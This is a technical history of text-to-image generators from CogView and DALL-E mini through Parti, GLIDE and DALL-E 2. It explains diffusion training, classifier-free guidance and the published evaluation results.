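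CogView was trained on an eighth as many pairs as DALL-E and had a third as many parameters, yet it got almost the same FID on MS-COCO (27.1 against 27.5), and a better one on blurred images. It made up for its smaller dataset of 30 million pairs by going through it about 29 times. With 6,144 sequences per batch and 144,000 steps, it processed roughly 960 billion tokens, compared with DALL-E's 560 billion. (Ding and colleagues give 96 and 56 billion, but calculating from the batch sizes and step counts gives ten times as many.) Multiplying parameters by tokens suggests that CogView used a little over half of DALL-E's training compute.

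DALL-E's score on MS-COCO did not require 250 million image-caption pairs. They may well have mattered for things that MS-COCO doesn't cover, such as cartoons and unusual objects, but nobody could compare the two models' pictures of those because DALL-E was private.

The 12-billion-parameter version of **ruDALL-E**, Sber's full-size copy of DALL-E, took 20,352 GPU-days, or about 490,000 GPU-hours, more than six times as many as CLIP on the same type of GPU. Sber called the whole project the largest computing task in Russia. The image-caption pairs came from web pages, existing research datasets and classic art, according to Serokell's *How Sber Built ruDALL-E*. The upload history of ai-forever's *rudalle-Malevich* (2021) shows that the smaller version was online by 2 November 2021.

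**DALL-E mini**, at the other extreme, cost less than $200 for its final training run at rental prices, plus about $1,000 for experiments. Its image-caption pairs were all public and came from CC3M, CC12M and 2 million images in YFCC100M, according to Hugging Face's *DALL·E Mini Model Card*. The volunteers saved most of the cost by starting from already trained models. They used VQGAN as the tokenizer, the language model BART to encode the prompt, and CLIP to select the best 8 of 128 pictures. They also used only 256 image tokens per picture.

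DALL-E mini drew a good logo of an armchair in the shape of an avocado, but it drew faces badly and its animals were usually unrealistic. The prompt "a logo of a computer" produced nothing relevant, while "an illustration of a computer" worked. The developers acknowledged that DALL-E's images were much better.

One of them, Boris Dayma, kept working on the model, and Weights & Biases' *The Infrastructure Behind Serving DALL·E Mini* attributes its later improvement to better data, larger models and many small tweaks. The larger version, DALL-E Mega, trained on 32 times as much hardware as the first and processed more than 1.8 billion examples, counting repeats (Weights & Biases' *DALL·E Mega*). In early June 2022 the free web demo went viral. By then its training set had grown to 30 million public pairs, and users were making around 50,000 images a day, according to *Text-to-Image Goes Viral*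 in the newsletter The Batch. The demo soon changed its name to Craiyon. For many people it was the first text-to-image model they could try, since DALL-E 2 still had a waiting list.

### Parti: the same approach with up to 20 billion parameters

By the spring of 2022 the best new image generators were diffusion models, and DALL-E's approach looked outdated. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation*, showed in June that it could still compete. Their model at Google, Parti, also writes a 256 by 256 picture as 1,024 tokens from a codebook of 8,192 entries and predicts them one by one. But Google changed nearly everything around this core:

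- **Tokenizer.** Parti's tokenizer, ViT-VQGAN, trains partly against a discriminator, as a GAN does. This pushes the decoder to fill in plausible fine texture where DALL-E's left a blur. After training the transformer, the team also enlarged the decoder to about 600 million parameters and added a network that raises the resolution to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.
- **Transformer.** One part reads the prompt and another predicts the image tokens, instead of a single network handling both as one stream. In early tests with up to 750 million parameters, this arrangement worked better.
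- **Sampling.** Parti uses classifier-free guidance, a method from diffusion models that strengthens the effect of the prompt. It then needs only 16 candidates per prompt for a CLIP-like model to choose from.
- **Data.** Parti trained on LAION-400M, about 400 million pairs selected from ALIGN's 1.8 billion, and JFT-4B, Google's private collection of some 4 billion labelled images. JFT has labels instead of captions, so the program randomly used either the labels or a caption that another model had written.

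Parti's training schedule was also longer. It ran for 450,000 steps with 8,192 examples per batch, or 3.7 billion examples in total, more than eight times as many as DALL-E's.

Yu and colleagues trained four sizes of Parti on the same data, with the same tokenizer and ranking model. The table shows each model's zero-shot FID on MS-COCO (lower is better).

| Parameters | FID | What Yu and colleagues observed |
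|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 14.10 | |
| 750 million | 10.71 | |
| 3 billion | 8.10 | A marked jump in visual quality; some detailed scenes as good as the largest model's |
| 20 billion | 7.23 | Legible writing, better world knowledge, unusual viewpoints, more reliable small counts |

FID improved with each increase in model size, but by less each time. The last increase, from 3 billion to 20 billion parameters, improved it by less than one point. MS-COCO's ordinary captions probably hide some of the benefit of a larger model, so the team also wrote PartiPrompts, a set of about 1,600 prompts that range from "a rabbit" to a 67-word description of *The Starry Night*. On these, raters preferred the 20-billion model to the 3-billion one 62.7% of the time for caption match and 56.8% for realism. The larger model helped most with prompts for writing, an odd perspective or something imaginary,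 and hardly helped with plants and vegetables.

Given the prompt "a blue Porsche 356 parked in front of a yellow brick wall", the 3-billion-parameter model drew a clean-looking car that never existed, apparently a blend of several sports cars from the 1960s. Only the largest model, with 20 billion parameters, drew the right car and could write "Very Deep Learning" correctly on a sign. But when asked for the style of van Gogh, the 20-billion model mostly produced variations on *The Starry Night*, while the 3-billion model produced a variety of pictures.

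### Comparing Parti with real pictures

Yu and colleagues compared Parti with a search program that returned the training image that best fitted the prompt. On MS-COCO captions, raters judged the retrieved images more realistic only 54.8% of the time, and they preferred Parti's images for caption match 55.2% of the time. On PartiPrompts, where a suitable training image often didn't exist, they preferred Parti's images 75.9% of the time for caption match and 63.2% for realism. The realism result is surprising because the retrieved images were existing pictures. Raters may have marked down pictures that didn't fit the prompt, and the fact that some web images are clip art may also have contributed.

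This is fairly good evidence that Parti did more than look up pictures, since looking them up worked worse. It also shows that looking up a picture among billions can work well for everyday captions.

### What still went wrong

Parti could usually draw up to seven objects of one kind, but when the prompt asked for ten red apples, the eight top-ranked images had between 6 and 11. All four images in a batch for "two baseballs to the left of three tennis balls" were wrong, and some of the baseballs were yellow and fuzzy. Parti placed objects on the left or right more or less at random. When a prompt described a plate with "no bananas", the image tended to include bananas. The largest model had great difficulty drawing a horse on top of an astronaut.

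Some errors came from the training captions. When asked for the Great Pyramid, which is Khufu's, Parti often drew Khafre's, the middle pyramid at Giza. Khafre's stands on higher ground and looks taller, so people often label pictures of it "the Great Pyramid".

Yu and colleagues pointed out that WordsEye, a rule-based program from 2001, could handle counting, negation, relative size and position exactly. WordsEye arranged ready-made 3D objects and could depict far less than Parti. But its precision suggests that failures at these tasks are specific to learning from image-caption pairs, or at least to the way models learned from them in 2022.

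### How much of the improvement came from size?

The four Parti models provide the clearest evidence in this family that larger models generate better images, but they differ in more than size. The 20-billion-parameter model started with a text encoder already trained on text and on image-caption pairs, which the paper describes as the default only for that size. In a test with the 3-billion-parameter model, this pretraining helped only marginally, so it probably explains little of the larger model's advantage.

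Size explains much less of the gap between DALL-E and Parti. The smallest Parti has about a thirty-fourth of DALL-E's parameters, yet its FID of 14.10 is roughly half of DALL-E's. Other differences must account for that, and the candidates are the sharper tokenizer, guidance, the split transformer, the machine-written captions, more pairs and longer training. Yu and colleagues did not remove these one at a time at full scale. The tokenizer is a likely cause of the better FID in particular, because DALL-E's missing detail was known to worsen its score.

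None of the experiments isolates the effect of the number of pairs either. All four Parti models were trained on the same data, and the replications of DALL-E changed the data, model size and design together.

Parti showed that diffusion was not the only way to reach the image quality of 2022. Its FID was nearly equal to that of Imagen, Google's diffusion model from the month before, and it could follow long prompts and write words on signs. Google published the test prompts but kept the model private.

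## Diffusion models and guidance

A diffusion model works on the whole picture at once, whereas DALL-E and Parti build it patch by patch. The model starts from random noise and removes a little at each of many steps until a picture is left. OpenAI's GLIDE, a diffusion model from December 2021, was trained on the same image-caption pairs as DALL-E and clearly beat it. Much of its success came from guidance, a way of making the model follow its prompt more closely.

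### Adding noise

Diffusion models learn to turn noise into images, such as a photograph of a dog. This is hard, but the reverse is easy, so training adds noise to existing images to make examples for the model to learn from. Most later models follow the version in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020).

The program first scales the picture's pixel values to lie between −1 and 1. It then draws a random number for each value from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. These random numbers are the noise, ε. With x_0 for the original picture, the noisy picture at step t is:

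x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The number ᾱ_t starts near 1 and falls towards 0. In principle the process adds a little noise at each of 1,000 steps, with a variance β_t that rises from 0.0001 to 0.02, and ᾱ_t is the product of (1 − β) over all the steps so far. In practice the program can jump straight to any step, because many small doses of such noise add up to one larger dose of the same kind. With these settings, the mixture changes as follows:

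| Step | Weight of the picture | Weight of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 250 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 500 | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 1.00 |

### Predicting the noise

Training repeats four steps:

1. The program takes a picture from the training data.
2. It picks a step t and some noise at random, and mixes the noise into the picture with the formula above.
3. The network receives the noisy picture and the step number, and predicts the noise. Its prediction, ε_θ(x_t, t), has one number for each pixel value.
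4. The program compares the prediction with the noise it really added, and adjusts the weights to make the squared error smaller.

The quantity that training reduces is the average, over pictures, steps and noise, of:

L = ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

Suppose a pixel has the value 0.8, the noise for it is −0.5, and t is 250. The noisy value is 0.72 × 0.8 + 0.69 × (−0.5) = 0.23. If the network predicts −0.3 instead of −0.5, this pixel contributes 0.2² = 0.04 to the error. Predicting the noise is equivalent to predicting the picture, because the first formula can be solved for x_0. Here the predicted noise gives an original value of (0.23 + 0.69 × 0.3) / 0.72 = 0.61, which is somewhat darker than the true value of 0.8.

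The network cannot tell from a single noisy pixel how much of its value is noise, so it has to use the surrounding pixels. At low noise levels, it is enough to learn textures, such as smooth sky and rough fur. At high noise levels, only faint outlines remain, so the network has to learn which arrangements of shapes and colours are common in pictures.

In a text-to-image model, the network also receives the caption. If the caption is "a dog on a beach", a vague brown patch on a yellow background is easier to interpret, so a network that uses the caption makes smaller errors.

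### From noise to a picture

To generate a picture, the program fills an image with pure noise and treats it as step 1,000. It then works backwards. At each step the network predicts the noise, and the program subtracts a small part of the prediction and adds some fresh noise z:

x_{t−1} = (1/√(1 − β_t)) · (x_t − (β_t/√(1 − ᾱ_t)) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) + σ_t · z

The number σ_t sets the amount of fresh noise, which is zero at the last step. At step 500, the program subtracts only about 1% of the predicted noise.

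Removing all the noise in one step would give a blur, because pure noise is compatible with any picture and the prediction with the smallest squared error is an average of them. Small steps avoid this because each one slightly narrows down what the picture could be. Ho and colleagues looked at the picture implied by the prediction at each stage and found that large shapes appeared first and details last.

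Early diffusion samplers are slower than GANs because they run the network 1,000 times per picture, while a GAN's generator runs once. Later samplers skip most of the steps.

### From physics to ImageNet, 2015 to 2021

The idea behind diffusion models comes from statistical physics, which describes how structure dissolves when particles spread at random. In *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics*, Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues (2015) proposed slowly destroying the structure in data and training a model to restore it. They tested this on a spiral of points, handwritten digits, tree bark, artificial images of overlapping circles, and CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs. On the digits, their model scored 317 on a measure of how well it fitted the data, close behind an early GAN's 325. The method could also fill in a missing 100-by-100-pixel square in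 a picture of bark, continuing a crack from the edge.

Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues also showed that a diffusion model is easy to steer. A program can nudge every step towards pictures with a desired property, and guidance uses the same principle.

In 2020, Ho and colleagues wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had yet shown that diffusion models could generate high-quality pictures. Their model reached an FID of 3.17 on CIFAR-10, slightly better than the 3.26 of the best GAN that also worked without class labels. On larger pictures of bedrooms it scored 4.90, worse than the 2.35 of a good GAN.

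Much of the improvement came from a small change to the loss. The theory behind diffusion gives each step a different weight in training. With those weights, the model's FID on CIFAR-10 was 13.51. Ho's team weighted every step equally instead, and the FID fell to 3.17. The theoretical weights heavily emphasize nearly clean pictures, where the remaining errors are too small for people to see. Equal weights shift training toward the harder, noisier steps. The formula for L above uses equal weights.

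Alex Nichol and Prafulla Dhariwal at OpenAI then reduced the number of steps needed. In their *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2021), the network learns how much randomness to add at each backward step, which Ho's team had fixed in advance. Three months later, *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) improved the network's design and added the first form of guidance. The table shows its results on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels. Precision is roughly the share of generated pictures that resemble real ones, and recall is roughly the share of real pictures that resemble something the model generates.

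| Model | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN-deep, the best earlier GAN | 6.95 | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| Diffusion, unguided | 10.94 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Diffusion, guidance scale 1 | 4.59 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Diffusion, guidance scale 10 | 9.11 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

Dhariwal and Nichol saw that the GAN generated good images of ostriches and cheeseburgers but with little variety, which fits its low recall. The diffusion model also produced close-ups of ostrich heads and views of cheeseburgers from several angles.

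Diffusion models overtook GANs on ImageNet, a dataset that was available for training both and contains no captions, so image-caption pairs from the web played no part in this result. Computing power may have contributed, since Nichol and Dhariwal had found that diffusion models improve reliably with more of it. But adding guidance alone was enough to change the same diffusion model from much worse than the GAN to much better.

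### Classifier guidance

Dhariwal and Nichol suspected that GANs had been ahead of diffusion models partly because they could trade variety for quality, which diffusion models had no way to do. BigGAN's users made this trade by keeping the model's random input close to typical values, which gave cleaner but more conventional pictures.

Classifier guidance provides one. It needs a second network, a classifier trained to recognise objects in noisy pictures. At each step, the diffusion model proposes a next picture with mean μ and variance Σ. The program calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's probability for the wanted class y, and shifts the mean accordingly:

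μ̂ = μ + s · Σ · ∇ log p(y | x_t)

The symbol ∇ stands for the list of those effects, and s is the guidance scale. The Big Sleep and VQGAN+CLIP used the same kind of calculation to search for a generator's input. In guided diffusion, it only adjusts a process that would produce a reasonable picture without it.

In theory, a guidance scale of 1 is correct for a diffusion model trained without class labels. When Dhariwal and Nichol tried it, the classifier assigned the finished images a probability of about 50% for the intended class, but the images didn't look like that class. With a scale of 10, the model produced recognisable corgis when the intended class was Pembroke Welsh corgi.

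A guidance scale of s raises the classifier's probability to the power s. If two images are otherwise equally plausible, but the classifier gives one a corgi probability of 0.9 and the other 0.6, the first is 1.5 times as likely to be generated at a scale of 1. At a scale of 10, it is about 58 times as likely (1.5¹⁰). At high scales the model therefore produces mostly very typical corgis, which is why recall falls.

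Classifier guidance has two practical limits. Ordinary classifiers don't work on very noisy pictures, so the method needs one trained specially for them. *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) also points out that a classifier covers a limited number of classes, while a prompt can describe any combination of things.

### CLIP guidance

CLIP scores how well any text fits an image, so it can take the classifier's place. Dhariwal and Nichol suggested this in their paper. With f for CLIP's image encoder, g for its text encoder and c for the caption, the shift becomes:

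μ̂ = μ + s · Σ · ∇ (f(x_t) · g(c))

The dot product f(x_t) · g(c) is larger when the image and caption embeddings point the same way. Katherine Crowson, who had released VQGAN+CLIP, was already guiding diffusion models with the public version of CLIP in 2021. That version had not been trained on noisy images, so the hobbyists' programs needed extra measures, such as scoring many altered copies of each image. OpenAI trained a new CLIP on noisy images for GLIDE, and it gave results at least as good without these measures.

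### Classifier-free guidance

Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans at Google found a way to do without the second network. They presented the method at a workshop in 2021 and described it in full in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022).

During training, the program deletes the caption or class label from a random 10 or 20% of the examples. The network therefore learns to predict noise both with a caption and without one. To generate a picture, the program runs the network twice at each step, once with the caption c and once with an empty caption ∅, and exaggerates the difference:

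ε̂ = ε_θ(x_t | ∅) + s · (ε_θ(x_t | c) − ε_θ(x_t | ∅))

Suppose that for one pixel the network predicts noise of 0.2 without the caption and 0.5 with it. The caption has raised the prediction by 0.3. With a scale of 3, the program uses 0.2 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.1. A scale of 1 would give 0.5, the ordinary prediction with the caption, and a scale of 0 would ignore the caption. The value of 1.1 lies well outside both predictions, so the program is removing noise that the network did not predict under either condition. It pushes the picture away from what is likely in general and towards what is likely only with this caption. (Ho and Salimans write the formula with a strength w that equals s − 1, so a scale of 3 is a w of 2.)

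The difference between the two predictions works like a built-in classifier. By Bayes' rule, if a picture is much more likely with the caption than without it, the caption is a good guess for that picture. *Generative Models* (2026) explains that this tends to give better pictures than a separate classifier does, because a diffusion model has to account for the whole picture, while a classifier can get the label right from a small part of it, such as a dog's ears.

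Ho and Salimans also suspected that the good FID scores of classifier guidance might come partly from fooling the image classifier that FID relies on, because classifier guidance changes pictures to score better on an image classifier. Their own method uses no classifier and still produced similar scores, which largely rules out that explanation.

### What guidance costs

Ho and Salimans measured the trade-off on ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels. Besides FID, they used the Inception Score, which is higher when a classifier can confidently assign each picture to one class and the pictures cover many classes. The score does not measure variety within a class.

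| Scale s | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no guidance) | 7.27 | 82 |
| 1.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 2 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 5 | 21.53 | 421 |

A little guidance improves both scores. With more guidance, the pictures become clearer examples of their class but more alike, and FID gets worse because real photographs vary more. Strong guidance also made the colours too saturated.

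The loss of variety can reinforce stereotypes. When OpenAI's researchers asked a small version of GLIDE for "a religious place", it tended to draw church-like buildings, and guidance strengthened this tendency. Ho and Salimans warned that less variety could be harmful where some kinds of people or things are already rare in the data.

The other drawback of classifier-free guidance is that it is slower, because it runs the network twice at each step. When Ho and Salimans halved the number of steps to compensate, their best FID was 3.02, slightly worse than the 2.97 of classifier guidance.

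### GLIDE: the same pairs as DALL-E

*GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal et al., 2021) described OpenAI's first large text-to-image diffusion model. Aditya Ramesh, who had invented DALL-E, was a co-author. GLIDE used DALL-E's dataset and roughly the same training compute, so the two models offer the closest thing to a controlled comparison in this period.

GLIDE consists of two diffusion models. The first has 3.5 billion parameters and generates a 64×64-pixel image. About 1.2 billion of these parameters are in a transformer that encodes the prompt, and its output feeds into every attention layer of the image network. The second model has 1.5 billion parameters and enlarges the image to 256×256. After the main training run, the team trained the first model a little longer with 20% of the captions deleted so that it could use classifier-free guidance.

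| | DALL-E | GLIDE |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 250 million pairs | The same |
| Training compute | | Roughly the same |
| Parameters | 12 billion | 3.5 billion, plus 1.5 billion for enlarging |
| Examples processed, counting repeats | 440 million | 5.1 billion (64-pixel model) |
| How it represents a picture | 1,024 tokens | Pixels |
| Guidance | None | Classifier-free |

The comparison between GLIDE and DALL-E is not fully controlled. Based on the number of training steps and the batch size, GLIDE's main model went through the dataset about 20 times, while DALL-E went through it less than twice. GLIDE could do this with a similar amount of total compute because it needed much less compute per example. Some of GLIDE's lead may therefore come from additional training on the same pairs.

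Training was also easier, because ordinary 16-bit arithmetic worked without DALL-E's special measures.

GLIDE could draw a corgi in a bow tie and a birthday hat, with convincing shadows and reflections, and it usually put colours on the right objects. It failed on some more unusual prompts, including a cat with eight legs, a car with triangular wheels and a mouse hunting a lion.

The team also trained a version to fill in erased parts of a picture. A user could generate a picture of a cosy living room, erase a piece of the wall and ask for a painting of a corgi there, then add a coffee table and a vase of flowers in the same way. This allowed users to build scenes that were too complex for a single prompt.

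### Which form of guidance worked better

Nichol and colleagues compared CLIP guidance with classifier-free guidance on captions from MS-COCO. CLIP guidance scored higher when they used CLIP to measure how well the pictures fitted the captions. They suspected that CLIP guidance was producing pictures whose CLIP scores overstated the fit, so they asked people to compare the pictures.

They converted the answers into Elo scores, a rating system from chess. Two models with equal scores should each win half the time. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 400 means winning ten times for every loss.

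| Guidance | Realism | Caption match |
|---|---|---|
| None | −89 | −106 |
| CLIP | −73 | 29 |
| Classifier-free | 83 | 111 |

CLIP guidance made pictures match their captions better but hardly made them more realistic. Classifier-free guidance did better on both. These scores imply that people would prefer its pictures to those made with CLIP guidance about 71% of the time for realism and 62% for caption match. CLIP guidance had scored higher when CLIP itself was used to score the pictures, so a model shouldn't be evaluated with the same kind of network that guides it.

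By the end of 2021, the best way to make a generator follow a prompt no longer needed CLIP. The generator itself had to learn from image-caption pairs, and its own predictions could provide the signal for steering it toward the prompt.

### How much of GLIDE's lead was sharpness

The team then had people compare GLIDE with DALL-E, using 1,000 pairs of pictures for each question. The table shows how often they preferred GLIDE to the DALL-E setting that did better against it, counting each tie as half a win.

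| Comparison | Realism | Caption match |
|---|---|---|
| One picture from each model, no selection | 84% | 80% |
| CLIP selects DALL-E's best pictures | 87% | 69% |
| The same, with GLIDE's pictures passed through DALL-E's autoencoder | 66% | 61% |

Using CLIP to select among DALL-E's images considerably improved how well they matched their captions but not how realistic they looked. CLIP guidance had a similar effect on GLIDE. Even with CLIP selection, DALL-E did worse than GLIDE on both caption match and realism.

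The last row tests how much of GLIDE's lead came from sharpness. Passing GLIDE's pictures through DALL-E's autoencoder gives them the same blur as DALL-E's own. With this blur, GLIDE's lead over an even split shrank from 37 percentage points to 16 for realism, and from 19 to 11 for caption match. Sharpness therefore accounts for more than half of the lead in realism and somewhat less than half in caption match. Blur may have affected caption match because it makes things harder to recognise, or because people judge attractive pictures more generously.

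DALL-E's pictures could have been sharper without diffusion. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) passed real photographs through several autoencoders and compared the results with the originals. DALL-E's autoencoder had an FID of 32.01. One of their own also represented each patch of 8 by 8 pixels with a single token. It had a better FID, 1.49, even though its codebook had only 256 entries instead of 8,192. They had trained it partly against a discriminator, as Google later did for Parti. So most of DALL-E's blur probably came from the way OpenAI had trained the autoencoder, and a token-based model with a better one could have closed much of the gap.

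The remaining lead, 66% and 61%, is too large to be due to chance. It could come from diffusion, guidance, the extra passes through the data, or a mixture of these.

On MS-COCO, GLIDE's zero-shot FID was 12.24, compared with about 28 for DALL-E. It rose only to 12.89 when the team left out test images that resembled something in the training data. Two newer GANs had better scores, 9.33 for XMC-GAN and 8.12 for LAFITE, but they had trained on MS-COCO. Without that training, LAFITE's FID was 26.94. GANs had kept improving on the small dataset, but the gains did not carry over to a model that had not trained on it.

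### Guidance against model size

Nichol and colleagues also asked whether such a large model had been worth training. They trained a version with 300 million parameters on the same pairs, and had people compare both sizes with and without classifier-free guidance. These Elo scores come from a separate set of comparisons:

| Model | Realism | Caption match |
|---|---|---|
| 300 million parameters, unguided | −132 | −136 |
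| 3.5 billion parameters, unguided | −24 | −27 |
| 300 million parameters, guided | 28 | 71 |
| 3.5 billion parameters, guided | 133 | 141 |

The small model with guidance beat the large one without it. Based on the scores, it should win about 57% of comparisons for realism and 64% for caption match. Guidance added between 157 and 207 points, while making the model almost twelve times larger added between 70 and 109. Running the small network twice, as guidance requires, also takes much less computation than running the large one once.

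Size still helped when guidance was on, and the large guided model was the best of the four. The small model more often put attributes on the wrong object and had more trouble arranging several objects in a scene. But a team in 2021 that could make only one of the two improvements should have chosen guidance, which takes a few lines of code.

### Switching guidance on in latent diffusion

Guidance also improved the images generated by Rombach and colleagues' latent diffusion model, which works on compressed pictures. The model had 1.45 billion parameters and was trained on LAION-400M. With the same weights, its zero-shot FID on MS-COCO fell from 23.31 without guidance to 12.63 at a guidance scale of 1.5.

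| Model | Zero-shot FID on MS-COCO |
|---|---|
| DALL-E | about 28 |
| Latent diffusion, unguided | 23.31 |
| Latent diffusion, guided | 12.63 |
| GLIDE, guided | 12.24 |

The data, network and training are the same in the two middle rows. Without guidance, the model's FID was only a few points better than DALL-E's, and with guidance it was almost level with GLIDE's. If the unguided score is typical of diffusion models from that time, most of the improvement in FID since DALL-E came from guidance. This estimate is rough because the models also differ in other ways and FID is an imperfect measure. GLIDE also got its best FID at a guidance scale of 1.5, but people preferred its pictures at a scale of 3.

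Guidance also works in token-based models, where it exaggerates the prompt's effect on the predicted probabilities for the next token. Crowson described this on Twitter in 2022, and Make-A-Scene, a token-based model with 4 billion parameters, used it to reach an FID of 11.84. DALL-E's designers could in principle have done the same in 2021 if they had known about it.

### Large datasets on both sides

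All the text-to-image models in the ratings and the last table, apart from the GANs, were trained on hundreds of millions of pairs. The comparisons show that better methods got much more out of a large collection of pairs, but not what those methods would have achieved with a small one. Nobody in these experiments trained a guided diffusion model on a small collection such as CC3M, which has 3.3 million pairs.

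Guided diffusion can generate good images in ImageNet's 1,000 categories after training on 1.28 million labelled pictures. But a model trained only with those labels cannot take a written request such as "a corgi in a birthday hat".

OpenAI did not release the full GLIDE model because it worried about fake photographs. Instead, it released a model with 300 million parameters, trained on a separate collection that had been filtered to remove people, violent objects and certain hate symbols. Nichol and colleagues compared this model with another that had the same size and settings but was trained on DALL-E's full dataset. Both often produced realistic pictures, but the one trained on the full dataset was much better at unusual combinations, such as a hedgehog using a calculator. It was also better at drawing an orange triangle and a recycling symbol, although the filters were not meant to remove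 either. The team thought this was probably because the filtered dataset was smaller. The evidence is weak, since they showed only example pictures and the datasets differed in content as well as size, but it suggests that, with the method held fixed, the choice of pairs affected the range of things a model could draw more than how realistic its pictures looked.

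## DALL-E 2 and Imagen: connecting text encoders to diffusion

GLIDE trained its text encoder from scratch, using only the same image-caption pairs as the rest of the model. In the spring of 2022, OpenAI and Google each connected a diffusion model to a text encoder already trained on other data or for another purpose. OpenAI's DALL-E 2, announced in April, used CLIP, and Google's Imagen, announced in May, used T5, a language model trained only on text.

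### DALL-E 2: from caption to image embedding to picture

CLIP's image encoder turns a picture into an embedding. Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, trained a diffusion model to do the reverse, which is why they call their method unCLIP. For the prompt "a teddy bear on a skateboard in times square", it works like this:

1. CLIP's text encoder computes the embedding of the prompt.
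2. A network called the prior takes the prompt and its embedding, and generates an image embedding that a fitting picture could have.
3. The decoder, a diffusion model with 3.5 billion parameters, turns the image embedding into a picture of 64 by 64 pixels. It also receives the prompt.
4. Two smaller diffusion models enlarge the picture to 256 by 256 and then 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

With y for the caption, z for the image embedding and x for the picture, the two main stages multiply:

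P(x | y) = P(z | y) · P(x | z, y)

The prior supplies the first factor and roughly determines the picture's content and style. The decoder supplies the second and fills in whatever CLIP's embedding leaves out.

The prior is a diffusion model with a billion parameters that removes noise from an embedding instead of from pixels. It generates two embeddings for each prompt, and the program keeps the one that fits the caption's embedding better. The team also tried a prior that predicts the embedding token by token, as the first DALL-E did with pictures. The diffusion version gave better results with less training compute.

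Since CLIP places matching texts and images close together, one could skip the prior and give the decoder the caption's embedding. Ramesh and colleagues compared the options, using small models for the two that needed their own training:

| What the decoder receives | FID |
|---|---|
| Caption embedding, with a decoder trained on image embeddings | 16.55 |
| Caption embedding, with a decoder trained on caption embeddings | 9.16 |
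| Image embedding from the prior | 7.99 |

People preferred images made with the prior to images made by giving the decoder the caption's CLIP text embedding directly 57% of the time for realism and 53% for caption match, with a margin of error of about three points. The prior helped, but the simpler design came close.

Generating pictures from image embeddings also made new kinds of editing possible. A user could encode a picture and decode it again to get variations, or blend the embeddings of two pictures. Shifting a picture's embedding by the difference between the embeddings of two captions could turn a photo of a Victorian house into one of a modern house.

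### 400 million pairs that OpenAI left out

For DALL-E 2, OpenAI trained a new CLIP on the datasets of the original CLIP and the first DALL-E, about 650 million images in total. It trained the prior, the decoder and the enlarging models only on DALL-E's 250 million pairs, because adding CLIP's noisier pairs had made the pictures worse in early tests.

Ramesh and colleagues mention this in one sentence and give no figures, so it is weak evidence. Still, it suggests that poor captions harm a generator more than they harm a matching model. It also means that by early 2022 OpenAI had more pairs than it could usefully use for this purpose, and that it was now limited more by their quality than by their number.

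### More varied than GLIDE, but no more realistic

DALL-E 2's decoder is a modified GLIDE, trained on the same pairs, so comparing the two models shows fairly directly what the CLIP embeddings added. The table gives the share of comparisons DALL-E 2 won, again with a margin of error of about three points.

| Question | DALL-E 2 preferred to GLIDE |
|---|---|
| Which picture looks more realistic? | 48.9% |
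| Which picture fits the caption better? | 45.3% |
| Which set of 16 pictures is more varied? | 70.5% |

DALL-E 2's images were about as realistic as GLIDE's, matched their captions slightly less well and were clearly more varied. When the team strengthened guidance for the prompt "a green vase filled with red roses", GLIDE's pictures converged on the same camera angle, colour and size. In DALL-E 2, the image embedding fixes these features before the decoder starts, so guiding the decoder doesn't change them. Each new embedding from the prior can still give a different vase.

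OpenAI's product page, *DALL·E 2*, reports that raters preferred the system to the first DALL-E 88.8% of the time for realism and 71.7% of the time for caption match. Much of that progress had probably happened by December 2021, with GLIDE, but OpenAI kept the full GLIDE model private, so the public saw it all at once in April 2022. The public version of DALL-E 2 may also have been better than the tested one, because OpenAI trained it for longer, on a larger dataset filtered for attractive and safe pictures.

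### Red cubes and blue cubes

DALL-E 2 was worse than GLIDE at putting properties on the right objects. For "a red cube on top of a blue cube", it often mixed up the colours. Ramesh and colleagues suspected that CLIP's embedding records which colours and objects are present but not which colour belongs to which object. CLIP's training rarely requires such distinctions. To check, they encoded pictures with CLIP and decoded them again, and the reconstructions swapped colours between objects. They had also let the decoder read the prompt directly, hoping to avoid this problem, but it made little difference.

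However, the embedding holds more information than CLIP's classifications suggest. When the team encoded a picture of an apple labeled "iPod", CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 99.98%, but the decoder produced apples and never an iPod.

DALL-E 2 also garbled text in its images. When prompted for a sign that says "deep learning", it drew signs with nonsense on them. One possible reason is that CLIP's embedding does not record spelling precisely. The text encoder also receives words as tokens, which hide the individual letters.

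Outside researchers soon tested the public version. In *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022) tried 14 deliberately hard prompts and got ten pictures for each. Five prompts produced at least one fully correct picture, but none produced ten. DALL-E 2 almost always included all the objects if there were only two or three, and it usually showed each requested property somewhere in the picture. But when given the prompt "an old man is talking to his parents", it never showed the man with two people older than him.

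Conwell and Ullman (2022), in *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*, used simpler prompts and more judges. They combined 15 relations, such as "on" and "kicking", with randomly chosen objects and characters to make 75 prompts. They then asked 169 people to mark which of 18 pictures matched each prompt. Participants accepted 22% of the pictures on average, ranging from 87% for "a child touching a bowl" to 11% for "a monkey touching an iguana".

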